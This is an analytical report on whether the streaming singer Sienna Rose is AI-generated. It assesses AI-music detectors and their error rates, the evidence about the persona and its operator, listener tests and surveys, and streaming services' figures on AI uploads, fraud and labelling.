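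*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) independently tested 11 detectors, including Deezer's published method, on songs from ten generators. It left each generator out of the training data in turn to test how well the detectors worked on songs from a generator absent from their training data.

| Test of Deezer's published method | Human tracks wrongly flagged | AI tracks missed |
|---|---|---|
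| 10-second clips, known generators | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 30-second clips, known generators | 0.66% | 1.22% |
| Suno left out of training | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Udio left out of training | 2.2% | 61.3% |
| Google's Lyria RealTime left out of training | 0.6% | 97.3% |
| Human music from an unfamiliar collection | 5.6% | |
| Human tracks remixed by AI | | 36.8% |

The results for Suno matter most here because Pex named it as the likely source of the five songs it tested. Liu and colleagues used Suno versions 2 to 3.5, which were several versions old when Sienna Rose's songs were released. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) filled part of this gap with 5,000 tracks from Suno version 5 and 5,000 human tracks. After training on such tracks, the published method missed fewer than 1% of the generated songs in the test, and 99.9% of the songs it flagged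 were generated. Two of the paper's six authors work at Deezer.

The method fails mainly by missing AI songs. When Afchar and colleagues trained their first network on one type of decoder and tested it on another, its accuracy was often close to zero, well below the 50% that guessing would give. They concluded that the network detects the traces it was trained on and classifies everything else as human. It therefore misses songs from a new generator until the developers add examples of them.

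Processing a song after it is generated can have the same effect. In the first experiment, some common kinds of editing and file conversion hid most of the traces, while accuracy on human recordings stayed above 99%. Retraining the detector on processed songs restored most of the lost accuracy, and Dugelay and colleagues designed a version that withstands one common type of change. Because processing causes many more misses than false alarms, it is unlikely to cause a human singer's songs to be flagged, but it could explain why some of Sienna Rose's albums were not flagged.

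Some other detectors raise many false alarms. In Liu and colleagues' main test, one neural network made no mistakes on human music, but it wrongly flagged about 72% of the tracks in a separate collection of songs, which were certainly human because they were all uploaded before 2010. Two commercial products also did worse than Deezer's method. Resemble AI wrongly flagged 70.8% of human tracks. Ircam Amplify wrongly flagged 9% of human tracks and missed 28.9% of AI tracks, although it caught every song from Suno. The comparison did not include Pex, so it does not support Pex's description of its own product as "industry-leading".

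A flag is harder to interpret when a song is partly human. Liu and colleagues had an AI model remix human recordings according to musicians' suggestions, and Deezer's published method flagged 63.2% of the results, so a flag does not establish that a track is fully AI-generated. A higher score does not mean that more of the song is AI-generated either, and Afchar and colleagues warn against reading the score as a "percentage of AI content".

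The traces also differ between instruments. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) compares human and generated versions of the instruments in mixed songs at frequencies up to 5,000 Hz. The generated guitar differs noticeably from the human version above about 2,500 Hz, while the difference is very subtle for vocals and almost absent for bass. A song with a human singer and a generated backing track could therefore be flagged, and the traces might be easier to find in the guitar than in the voice. Deezer's method normally uses frequencies above 5,000 Hz, where the results could differ.

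### How many human tracks a small error rate would flag

Even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes if it checks enough songs. Suppose a streaming service receives 100,000 new tracks in a day and 34% are AI-generated, the share of uploads that IBTimes UK quoted from Deezer. The other 66,000 are human-made. The published error rates would produce the following numbers of false alarms.

| Share of human tracks wrongly flagged | Where the rate comes from | False alarms per day |
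|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | Deezer researchers' test with Suno and Udio | about 20 |
| 0.66% | Liu and colleagues, 30-second clips | about 440 |
| 2.0% | Liu and colleagues, 10-second clips | 1,320 |
| 5.6% | Liu and colleagues, unfamiliar human music | about 3,700 |

At the lowest rate, about 7,000 human tracks a year would carry a false label. At 0.66%, the number would be about 160,000.

At the error rates for 30-second clips, the software would flag about 33,600 AI tracks and 440 human ones, so roughly one flag in 80 would be wrong. That share depends on how common AI music is. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 tracks were AI-generated, as might be the case in an older part of the catalogue, the same software would flag about 990 AI tracks and 650 human ones, and about four flags in ten would be wrong.

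Dugelay and colleagues warn that a false accusation can do a musician irreparable financial and reputational harm, so they want a person to review the results before a service takes action. The BBC's reporter recognised this risk and apologised to Sienna Rose in case she turned out to be real.

A false alarm is less likely in her case than for a single song chosen at random. If a human singer uploaded 45 tracks, a 0.66% error rate would produce on average 0.3 false flags, and a 5.6% rate would produce 2.5. Neither is close to a majority of her albums. However, songs by one artist often share a microphone, a producer and studio software, so something that triggers a false alarm in one may do so in all. For this reason, the error rates can't be multiplied together to conclude that the chance of a mistake is one in many billions. For example, a producer might have cleaned up every vocal with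 a program that contains a similar decoder, though nobody has offered evidence of this.

### Release rate, sound and pictures

One piece of circumstantial evidence is how quickly the songs came out. The BBC counted at least 45 tracks uploaded between 28 September and 5 December 2025, or about one every day and a half. Morris found 32 songs on two albums and two EPs between September and December, iMusician found 36 tracks in all, and Handy found ten albums in four months. None of them explains how they counted. The totals may differ because the same song can appear on more than one release, because one reporter called an EP an album, or because the operator deleted some songs between the counts.

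Even 32 songs in one autumn is a lot for a newcomer, and Morris notes that Rolling Stone called the pace "implausible". But a singer could upload ten years of recordings at once, or a company could release several musicians' work under one name. Either would probably leave some trace, such as an old demo, a bandmate or someone at a studio who remembers the sessions. There is no sign of any such history, so the number of songs is fairly good evidence that they are AI-generated.

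The sound of the songs is weaker evidence. The BBC reported a hiss running through "Under the Rain" and "Breathe Again" and described it as common in songs from Suno and Udio. But Sienna Rose's Spotify biography, which RouteNote summarises, describes her music as having the "analog textures" of 1960s soul, and recordings from that period often have tape hiss. A human producer might add the same noise on purpose, and a generator trained on old soul records might reproduce it, so hiss does little to distinguish human-made from AI-generated music in this genre.

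Listeners also disagree about the drums. The BBC article lists "inconsistent drum patterns" as a sign of AI, while IBTimes UK reports complaints that the patterns are too uniform. People could make either complaint about almost any record, since drummers can be uneven and drum machines are perfectly regular. Others complained that the lyrics are bland and that the singer never departs from the melody or sings with less restraint in the final chorus. The same is true of many human singers, and people who already suspect AI are likely to hear signs of it.

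In AI-generated music, Liu and colleagues found piano passages with more than ten notes at once, guitar notes beyond the end of the fretboard, wind parts that leave no time to breathe, and syllables that sound like lyrics but mean nothing. A musician could check Sienna Rose's songs for similar flaws. The press accounts mention none, but the absence of such flaws would not show that a human played the parts.

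A Reddit user quoted by IBTimes UK noticed that the list of similar artists on Sienna Rose's Spotify profile was full of AI R&B acts, all with releases only from 2025. Such a list mostly reflects which artists the same people listen to, so it doesn't show how her songs were made. Spotify may have been recommending these acts to the same listeners.

By January nobody had found a concert or a music video. This was not very strange at first, because many people who record at home never perform, but it became harder to explain as her audience grew. A singer with four million monthly listeners could earn far more from a few concerts than from streaming. An account in her name posted that she "may be going on tour in 2026", but in September RouteNote still knew of no live performance. The lack of performances is good evidence that the singer as presented does not exist, but it doesn't show whether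 someone else sang on the recordings.

The pictures also point to an invented singer. According to the BBC, the deactivated Instagram account had shown a series of very similar headshots with the soft, unreal lighting typical of image generators. A real singer might use AI to retouch her photographs, so the lighting alone proves little. The change in her appearance is stronger evidence, because a white, red-haired woman and a Black woman cannot both be accurate portraits of one singer. The remaining innocent explanation is that streaming services or reporters confused two people who released music as Sienna Rose. The name is common enough for that, but no second Sienna Rose has come forward.

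The new social media accounts contained videos instead of still pictures, and iMusician found several oddities in them: the singer's mouth opens without forming the words, a painting on the wall changes during one clip, and the writing on her jersey dress in another is nonsense. A TikTok user claimed to have found the woman whose videos were used to make some of these clips, with Sienna Rose's face placed over hers. iMusician treats this claim as unverified. If true, it would explain why the movements look more natural than expected in a fully generated video, and it would mean that someone used a real woman's appearance without asking her.

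One Instagram video shows Sienna Rose as a guest on a podcast. TechRadar's reporter considered it the decisive evidence, noting that the show has no name or social media tags and that nobody recognises the host, who has a vacant expression and wandering eyes. A real interview would be easy to confirm, because there would be a full episode and the host could say that Rose had been there. If the podcast does not exist, the clip is evidence of deliberate deception about the singer's identity, but not about the audio.

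### Could there be a human singer?

The accounts in Sienna Rose's name deny that she is invented. In one video she answers the allegation and says "I feel real". The video had disappeared from her Instagram page by the time iMusician published its article, but the South African outlet Newsroom ZA had already reposted it. Another TikTok video, captioned "just had to address this", reached 2.3 million views. The accounts also posted purported childhood photographs and a clip of her singing with an acoustic guitar. Some users reported that comments calling her AI kept disappearing.

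These denials are weak evidence because whoever made an AI persona could easily produce them too. It is also unclear whether the person who runs the accounts uploads the music. A fan or an impostor could have noticed that a popular singer had no social media and created the accounts. A real singer could easily settle the matter by performing one song live with a known musician or by giving a reporter the unedited vocal recordings. There is no report that Rose has done either.

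The BBC suggested that she might simply dislike publicity, or might be in a contract dispute and releasing music under another name. Either would explain the missing interviews, but not why two detectors flagged her songs or why nobody can find the podcast.

A more plausible alternative is that a real person uses AI to make the songs. TechRadar found that some listeners believed this, although more thought the singer was entirely artificial. The person could write the lyrics and generate the rest, as Telisha Jones does for Xania Monet. They could also sing a rough version and have a program rebuild it in a different voice, or sing the final vocal over a generated band. Deezer's tag is compatible with all of these methods. RouteNote likewise concludes that the evidence does not prove AI created every element of every song.

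There is therefore strong evidence, mainly from the two detectors, that the audio is generated. The main evidence that the singer is invented is the pictures, the videos and the lack of any witness, and it is also strong. There is much less evidence about whether a person wrote the words. Deezer's peak-finding method does not analyze lyrics, and a language model or a songwriter working quickly could have written bland ones.

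### Who runs the profile

The label credits have not led to a named person. Several songs appear to credit Broke, a label known for turning viral acts such as bbno$ and Ndotz into chart successes. Its website does not list Sienna Rose, but it does list Haven, whose song "I Run" first appeared with an AI-cloned vocal. That one earlier controversy is weak evidence that Broke knew how Sienna Rose's songs were made, because it involved a different act. Broke could also be credited because of a distribution deal, without having had any part in making the music.

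Nostalgic Records presents her as a real singer on its website. Its biography calls her "not just a performer, but a storyteller of the heart". Neither label had explained who she was when Eastern Eye reported on the BBC's enquiries.

The BBC, iMusician and RouteNote name no songwriter, producer or session musician. The closest thing to an identification is The Sun's claim that the person behind Let Babylon Burn also runs Sienna Rose. The two acts' joint release shows that their operators had some contact or were the same person, but it is weak evidence of a single operator because musicians who collaborate are usually different people. In September, RouteNote still described the operator as an unidentified creator or team. The distributor that delivers the songs must have an account holder to pay, so it could probably name somebody.

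### A Black singer invented by an unknown operator

Morris, a poet and critic, objects to the persona as well as the technology. African American communities created soul and R&B in the 1940s and 1950s while facing oppression, and she argues that these genres depend on authenticity. An AI song sold with the face of an invented Black woman takes the style without the people or the experience behind it. She notes that many of the most successful AI acts are presented as Black artists making Black music, and cites the gospel act Solomon Ray as another example.

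She contrasts this with sampling, in which a producer builds a new song around part of an old one. Hip-hop producers who sample funk and soul choose particular records, which listeners can trace and credit. A generator blends so many recordings that nobody can tell whose singing a given phrase came from. For Morris, this makes AI soul worse than ordinary imitation, because the musicians it draws on get neither recognition nor money. Human singers have also borrowed heavily from soul without paying anyone, but they had to learn to sing it, and audiences could see who they were.

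Morris also writes that the operator switched to images of a Black woman because the white, red-haired version "wasn't gaining enough traction". The order of events fits this explanation, but the motive is still a guess, because the music may have changed at the same time as the images and only the operator knows why either changed.

Part of the criticism depends on who the operator is. If a white producer or a company invented the singer, the case resembles the long history of white businesses profiting from Black music. That comparison fails if the operator is a Black songwriter, although listeners would still have been misled about who was singing. Morris quotes no reply from the operator. The videos in Sienna Rose's name respond to the claim that she is artificial, but the reports about them don't mention any response to the criticism about race.

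## Listening tests and surveys of the public

Deezer's software finds traces that people can't hear, so its results don't show whether Sienna Rose's listeners could have recognised the songs as AI-generated, or whether they would have cared. Recognition and attitude are separate, since people may stop playing a song only after learning that it was AI-generated, or like a voice they immediately recognise as generated. Researchers test recognition with blind tests of unlabelled music, and study attitudes by playing the same music under different labels or asking people directly.

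### What the 97% figure means

The most quoted result comes from an Ipsos survey commissioned by Deezer. Between 6 and 10 October 2025, Ipsos questioned 9,000 people aged 18 to 65 online in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Respondents listened to three tracks, two of them AI-generated, and judged whether each was fully AI-generated. According to Wendel, who announced the results for Deezer in November, 97% failed. In Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts*, Billboard's Kristin Robinson restated this as 97% of listeners being unable to tell an AI song from a human one.

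The survey counted anyone who misjudged even one of the three clips as having failed, O'Brien explained in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* for the technology site The Verge. The 97% therefore included people who got two answers right as well as people who got none.

Suppose a listener is right 70% of the time on each clip, and that one answer doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting all three right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. This listener would fail Deezer's test about 66% of the time, despite averaging 2.1 correct answers out of three. Someone who tossed a coin for each clip would fail 87.5% of the time.

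| Chance of being right on each clip | All three right (pass) | At least one wrong (fail) | At least two right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.9% | 27.1% | 97.2% |
| 70% | 34.3% | 65.7% | 78.4% |
| 50% (coin toss) | 12.5% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| 31% | 3.0% | 97.0% | 23.0% |

About 270 of the 9,000 respondents passed, far fewer than the roughly 1,125 expected from random guessing. The difference is too large to be luck. If the clips were equally hard, respondents were right only 31% of the time on each.

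One possible reason is that something in the clips misled people. Another is that people who heard no difference mostly assumed the music was human. If they called each clip AI-generated only 20% of the time, whether or not it was, their chance of passing would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%, almost exactly the survey's result. Results for each clip would help separate these explanations, but Deezer's announcement gives only the total.

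O'Brien got the three clips from Deezer and played them to ten people. One person got all three right, and 43% of the individual answers were correct. O'Brien considers this much less dire than 97% failing, but random guessing would average 50%, and 30 answers are too few to distinguish 43% from 50%. Several people said one song was so terrible and so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and wrongly answered that it was real.

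TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three clips were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. The survey played only three clips to its nine thousand listeners, so the failure rate could have been quite different with another human song. It also did not test soft soul like Sienna Rose's.

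### How well people did in academic tests

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of music. The researchers, at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, collected songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025. They paired these with songs by independent artists from a collection assembled in 2019, before Suno existed. The songs lasted between one and a half and four minutes, but participants spent an average of only about three minutes on each pair, so they generally did not hear both songs in full. Each person judged two random pairs and two pairs that the researchers chose because software rated the songs as very similar. A fifth pair, which included the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, served as an attention check. Of the 653 people who logged on, 308 passed the checks.

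Each pair contained exactly one AI song, but participants could also answer that both were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't decide. They gave one of these answers 43% of the time. When they chose one song, they were right 60% of the time. The rate was 53% for random pairs, which is statistically no better than guessing, and 66% for similar pairs, rising to 75% when the songs had lyrics. Because none of the other answers could be correct, only about 34% of all answers were right.

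People probably did better on similar pairs because the songs differed in fewer other ways. Differences in genre between a metal song and a pop song can hide the differences between a human and a machine, while listeners comparing two similar songs can focus on the voice and sound quality. Participants mentioned vocals and lyrics most often in their comments, and those who concentrated on vocals or technical details were right more often.

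Someone who hears Sienna Rose straight after Olivia Dean is a little like a listening-test participant given two similar songs. The listener on X to whom Spotify recommended her wrote that it "took me a few songs to realise she's AI". FBC News also quotes a TikTok music critic, Elosi57, who liked the music but found something "uncanny valley" about it, and decided it was AI after looking at the profile. People who noticed nothing had no reason to post about it, so these accounts don't show how often listeners noticed.

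In the Brazilian test, people who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of answering correctly compared with people who had played for less than a year, after allowing for age, language, formal training and other differences. That would raise a 60% chance of being right to about 84%. People who knew about AI music programs had about 2.4 times the odds of those who didn't, and older people did worse than younger ones. Formal musical education did not help. People with five to ten years of it appeared to do worse, but this effect disappeared when the researchers left playing experience out of the model. Formal education and playing experience overlap so much that their separate effects are hard to estimate.

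Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, found that musical experience did not help listeners tell AI music from human music. They gave the same two written briefs, one for calm music and one for upbeat, to Suno and to a producer at Myndstream, a company that makes music for relaxation and wellness. In September 2024 they played the four one-minute instrumentals to 152 people. About a third heard them without labels and had to say which were human. This group was right 56.9% of the time on the upbeat pair but 13.7% on the calm pair.

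The second result is too far below 50% for people to have been guessing. About 80% took the human calm piece for AI and 77% took the AI piece for human, so most of them heard a difference but drew the wrong conclusion. The producer had used digital instruments, and the brief specified "ambient synths and ethereal effects", which may have matched people's idea of what a machine sounds like. The test used only one human piece and one AI piece for each mood, so it shows that such mistakes happen but not how often. About 50 people is also a small sample for detecting an effect of musical experience, so this study doesn't contradict the Brazilian one.

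*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) describes a third experiment, which included soul. The researchers made 76 instrumental clips in 15 styles with Suno and a second generator, Stable Audio. They told one group that they would hear a mixture of human and AI music, although every clip was AI-generated. On a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 6 (definitely human), with a midpoint of 3.5, Suno's clips averaged 3.64 and Stable Audio's 2.88. Soul averaged 3.60 across the two programs, second to swing, but the differences between styles were not statistically significant overall. The average Suno clip left listeners undecided, but because the experiment included no human clips, it didn't measure how well people can tell AI music from human music.

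None of these experiments used the generators of late 2025, when most of Sienna Rose's songs appeared. Stammer and colleagues used Suno version 3.5, and the newest songs in the Brazilian study date from February 2025. Better vocals would make AI songs harder to identify, since participants relied on the vocals, though practice might help listeners, as knowing about AI music did. Participants in a blind test also know to listen for AI, which people usually don't do when a playlist is on in the background, so they probably notice it more often than ordinary listeners do.

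### The same music with a different label

The best way to find out whether people mind AI music is to play them the same recordings and change only what they believe about the composer. Because the sound is identical, any difference in the ratings comes from that belief.

Stammer and colleagues told one further group that AI had composed the clips and another that the clips came from film soundtracks. On a scale from 1 to 5, the first group's average liking was 2.88 and the second's was 3.18. People who had to guess the composer gave an average of 2.87, almost the same as those who were told it was AI. Suspecting that music is AI-generated may therefore lower people's liking as much as being told so, which would matter for an act rumoured to be AI-generated. But it is possible that neither lowers it, and that people rate music more highly when they imagine it in a film.

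The effect is also uncertain. When the researchers allowed for the participants' personalities, tastes and attitudes to AI, the gap shrank to 0.21 points, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.43. They conclude that attitudes to AI largely explain the difference. A simpler reading is that about 60 people per group were too few to measure a small effect. The researchers also asked about attitudes after the listening, so the label could have influenced the answers. The choice of program mattered more than the label, as people rated Suno's clips 0.59 points above Stable Audio's.

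In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) found a similarly small effect in a larger study. They played 300 American adults eight piano clips, four by composers such as Mozart and Ravel and four by an AI program called AIVA. For each clip, the screen showed either "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", and half of the labels were false. Participants imagined a story 57% of the time with the human label and 50% of the time with the AI label. They rated how engaging the stories were at 3.42 on a six-point scale with the human label and 3.23 with the AI label. The piece's real composer made no significant difference. In two smaller studies, Wu and Holmes had used longer descriptions of the supposed composer instead of a label, and most of the differences were not significant.

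An experiment in Singapore tested pop songs with vocals, which are closest to Sienna Rose's, and found that labelling them as AI-made did not worsen listeners' responses. *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that Suqi Chia, Andree Hartanto and Eddie Tong made eight happy pop songs with Suno and played 30-second excerpts to 64 students. Each student heard four songs under invented human names, such as Victoria Moore, and four labelled as AI, under names such as TuneSoft. The students reported more happiness, interest, awe and energy for the songs with the AI label, and were no less likely to want to hear or buy them. The study was small, the students' average age was 20, and the researchers had excluded people who guessed its purpose, who may have included some of those with the strongest views on AI music.

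Genre may explain part of the disagreement. In an earlier series of experiments, *AI composer bias*, an AI label lowered people's liking for classical pieces but made no difference for electronic music. A review of such studies, *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, suggests that the penalty is larger when AI authorship clashes with what people expect of a genre. Soul could be such a genre, since its fans value personal experience and a recognisable voice. But Stammer and colleagues found no sign that the label mattered more for soul than for trance, though their test did not include a singer.

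These experiments measure what people feel in the first minute, which may not match what they do afterwards. In the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026), the marketing researcher Andrew Edelblum and his student Joshua Poe report that 88% of consumers preferred human-made music in the abstract. After listening for a minute, people rated the same AI-generated song as highly when it was labelled as AI-made as when it was labelled as human-made. Yet even those who enjoyed it were 15% to 25% less willing to endorse it, which included replaying it, exploring the artist and sharing it. Poe's explanation is that people like the music but "just don't want to be seen liking it". Embarrassment would explain why they don't share a song, but it doesn't explain as well why they don't replay it alone.

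Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri also tested the effect of labels. Of the listeners given swapped labels, 72% preferred the calm piece by Suno, compared with 41% of those given correct labels. Of the 34 people who preferred that piece without seeing any labels, 32 believed a human had composed it. The result with swapped labels is good evidence that belief affects preference. The result without labels is weaker evidence, because those listeners may have liked the piece first and then assumed that anything they liked must be by a human. Even participants who strongly opposed AI in music chose the AI piece two-thirds of the time.

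### What people tell pollsters

People are much more negative in surveys than in these experiments. In their survey, Deezer and Ipsos asked many questions after the listening test.

| View of fully AI-generated music | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Services should label it clearly | 80% | All respondents |
| It threatens musicians' livelihoods | 70% | All respondents |
| It should earn lower payouts than human-made music | 69% | All respondents |
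| It should stay out of the main charts, where human songs compete | 52% | All respondents |
| Charts should treat it equally | 11% | All respondents |
| "I would like to know if a service recommends it" | 73% | Streaming users |
| "I would listen at least once, out of curiosity" | 66% | Streaming users |
| "I would like to filter it out" | 45% | Streaming users |
| "I would skip it without listening" | 40% | Streaming users |

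Far more people support labelling AI songs than keeping them out of the main charts. A slim majority, 52%, would keep them out, while 11% want them treated the same as other songs. The other 37% held neither view. Some may want a separate AI chart or a mark beside the title, and others may have no opinion.

The chart question covers only "100% AI-generated" songs, so it doesn't show what people would want for an act like Xania Monet, which has a human lyricist. Respondents who imagined a song made from a one-line prompt may have answered differently from those who imagined a poet setting her own lyrics to music. A chart compiler would have to distinguish between these cases.

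The payment question has a similar problem. Most services pay every owner the same rate per play, so paying less for AI-generated songs would require a new rule about which songs count as AI-generated, and a human musician wrongly flagged by a detector would lose money. The 69% agreed with a principle without weighing that risk, and many probably didn't know how streaming royalties work.

The order of the survey may also have affected the answers, because respondents first took a test that nearly all of them failed. After learning the results, 71% were surprised and 52% were uncomfortable that they couldn't tell the difference. People who feel that way are likely to welcome a label. Deezer also has a commercial interest, because it promotes itself as the service that tags AI music and keeps it out of recommendations. This doesn't cast doubt on Ipsos's counting, but Deezer paid for the questions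 and chose which answers to publicise.

An American survey by the consulting firm Bain found in May 2025 that about 62% of consumers were less likely to engage, or would not engage at all, with music that AI had generated in whole or in part. The figure includes people who would only be less likely to engage, which may be why it is so much higher than the 40% in Deezer's survey who would skip such music. Most people in Bain's survey accepted artists using AI as a tool, for example to develop a song or improve the sound of a vocal.

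The entertainment data company Luminate calculated a net score for AI in music, which is the share of people who are comfortable with it minus the share who are uncomfortable. The score fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November, most sharply among younger listeners, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). About a third of people were indifferent. If that share stayed the same and everyone else took a side, the comfortable group fell from about 27% to 23% and the uncomfortable group grew from about 40% to 43%, so three or four people in a hundred changing sides could account for the seven-point drop.

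Luminate didn't ask why people had changed their minds. Audrey Schomer, who wrote the report, suggests that musicians' campaigns and young people's worries about jobs may have contributed. The most unpopular use of AI was to make new songs in the style of an existing artist. The singer SZA complained about this in March 2026, when she asked why she was hearing AI covers of Olivia Dean, who had only just become famous. Sienna Rose's songs are not covers, and nobody has shown that the operator meant to imitate Dean, but listeners have compared the two singers so often that some people would probably put Rose's songs in this category.

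### What Sienna Rose's listeners did

Sienna Rose's audience grew by about 1.5 million in the two weeks after the first reports that she was probably AI-generated. This growth seems to conflict with polling in which 40% of streaming users said they skip AI music, but it doesn't necessarily show that respondents were insincere.

Sienna Rose's 28-day listener count could not have shown listeners leaving in the two weeks after 14 January, because anyone who stopped playing her that day would still have been counted until about 11 February. All 2.7 million earlier listeners could in theory have left in those two weeks while curious newcomers pushed the total up. In Deezer's survey, 66% of streaming users said they would try AI music once out of curiosity and 40% said they would skip it, so at least 6% must have said both.

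Play counts are better evidence. "Into the Blue" was still gaining about 134,000 plays a day between 24 January and 6 March, well after the BBC's report. Many people were still playing the song when they could have found the allegations by searching for her name. This suggests that publicity alone does not quickly drive an audience away. It does not show that listeners who knew about the allegations stayed, because most people don't look up a singer who comes on after their playlist ends.

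In Deezer's survey, 58% of streaming users believed that their service had never recommended fully AI-generated music to them, 25% were unsure, and the remaining 17% thought it had. Robinson thinks it very possible that some people who play AI songs are not fully aware of what they are hearing. Someone who intends to skip AI music can therefore still play Sienna Rose every day without realizing it.

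The experiments also suggest that some people would have kept listening after reading the news. An AI label lowered ratings only slightly or not at all, so someone who already liked "Into the Blue" might well have gone on liking it. If the Dayton study's results apply here, that person would have recommended it to fewer friends.

RouteNote found that Sienna Rose still had about 438,000 monthly listeners in September, eight months after the first reports. Some of them must have known by then that she was probably not a real singer. To find out how many knew and whether it changed their listening, a researcher would have to survey a sample of them and compare how often they played the songs before and after finding out.

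## What streaming services measured, and what labels and exclusions changed

Streaming services have play records that outsiders lack, and in 2026 several published figures on AI music. They also began labeling it, excluding it from recommendations or removing it. Sienna Rose lost most of her Spotify audience the same year, and the new rules are one possible cause.

### How much AI music arrives, and how much people play

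Deezer has published the most detailed figures, because it has checked new uploads with its own software since January 2025. IBTimes UK's article on Sienna Rose quoted an AI share of 34% of uploads, which was probably an older figure. Music Business Worldwide's *Number of fully-AI tracks uploaded daily* gives 39% for January 2026, and Mixmag's *Almost half of all music uploaded to Deezer daily is AI-generated* gives 44% for April. Deezer's 21 July statement, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), reports an average of 90,000 AI tracks a day for June. AI tracks made up more than half of all uploads on the busiest days, so their average share for the month may have been slightly lower.

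| Month in 2026 | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of uploads | Other tracks per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |

The number of other tracks hardly changed, so song generators account for nearly all the growth in uploads. Better detection may have raised the AI share a little, since a generated track that the software misses counts as human. But better detection can't explain the growth in total uploads, from about 154,000 a day to about 180,000.

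Other services report somewhat smaller shares. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) put AI music at about a third of new uploads to Apple Music in August. At Tidal, a smaller service, the share had passed 43% by November, according to *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026). Distributors send the same songs to many services, so the true shares should be fairly close. The reported figures may differ because the companies use different detection software or draw the line between AI-generated and AI-assisted music in different places.

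People play very little of this music. Deezer puts fully AI-generated tracks at 1% to 3% of all streams, and Barmack puts the share on Apple Music at less than 0.5% of listening.

The gap is so large partly because the upload share covers only one day's new uploads, while the listening share covers the whole catalogue, including decades of older recordings. Even if every song uploaded tomorrow were AI-generated, most people would keep playing songs they already know.

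Plays are also very unevenly distributed. GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) reports that most of the songs Tidal had flagged went unheard. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that 93% of AI music on Spotify gets few or no plays. Songs that nobody plays increase AI music's share of uploads but not its share of listening.

Deezer's further reason is that it keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The size of the effect is hard to judge because many new songs by human musicians also get few plays, and a fair test would need a period in which Deezer recommended tracks it had already identified as AI-generated.

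Sienna Rose's success is consistent with AI music's low share of listening, because an act can reach millions of people and still be a tiny part of the total. Spotify's *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception* puts the company's total payments for music at $10 billion in 2024. At $4 per thousand plays, that corresponds to 2.5 trillion plays a year, or about 6.8 billion a day. Her whole catalogue had an estimated 410,000 plays a day at the height of her popularity, or about one play in 17,000. If AI music had 0.5% of Spotify's plays, which is the most it has on Apple Music, that would equal the plays of about 80 acts of her size.

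### Fake plays

Many plays of AI tracks come from bots. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. It doesn't pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent.

Song generators can help streaming fraud escape detection. If bots play one unknown song a million times in a day, the service will probably notice. Someone with 10,000 generated songs can instead have bots play each one 100 times. No single song looks suspiciously popular, but the total is still a million plays, worth $4,000 a day at the rate used above. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* describes how some uploaders also make tracks just over 30 seconds long, because a play has to last about that long to earn a royalty.

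Based on Deezer's percentages, AI tracks account for at most about a third of the fake streams on the service. Out of every 1,000 streams, between 10 and 30 are of AI tracks. If 85% of those are fraudulent, AI tracks receive between 8.5 and 25.5 of the 80 fake streams in every 1,000 (8% of all streams). This calculation applies the AI share for June 2026 to fraud rates from 2025. If AI tracks had a smaller share of listening in 2025, they also had a smaller share of the fraud.

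Deezer concludes that people upload AI tracks mainly for fraud, but the 85% doesn't quite establish this because it is the share of streams that are fraudulent, not the share of uploaders. A few people with large bot networks could produce most of the fake streams while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that hardly anyone plays. Deezer also pushes the percentage up by keeping AI tracks out of recommendations, which reduces genuine plays, while bots don't need recommendations to find a song. The fraudulent share could be lower on a service that recommends AI music.

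The 85% average is weak evidence about Sienna Rose, because songs with almost no real listeners dominate it, and many real people have described hearing her. It can't confirm iMusician's suspicion that bots produced her early streams.

The figures show that removing fraudulent streams protects musicians' income most. Suppose Deezer had $1 million to share out and paid for every stream. AI tracks would collect between $10,000 and $30,000. If Deezer removed all the fraudulent streams, 920 of every 1,000 streams would remain, and between 1.5 and 4.5 of those would be of AI tracks, which would then collect between about $1,600 and $4,900. Refusing to pay for these genuine plays as well would save only that $1,600 to $4,900.

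In July Deezer went further and said it would take down AI tracks that are used for fraud or that nobody has played for six months. Removing unplayed songs makes the catalogue smaller but doesn't affect other musicians' royalties. It also makes wrongly flagging a human-made track a more serious mistake. Deezer says this happens to fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks, which would be fewer than nine of the roughly 90,000 that arrive each day. Anyone affected would most likely be an unknown musician, since a song with regular genuine listeners wouldn't meet either condition for removal.

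### Spotify's AI Persona badge

In January, when reporters asked about Sienna Rose, Spotify said that it did not "promote or penalise" tracks made with AI tools, according to The Post Millennial. But on 11 August, it announced a badge for artist profiles whose identity "may be AI-generated and does not represent a real person", and said it would stop recommending their music by default.

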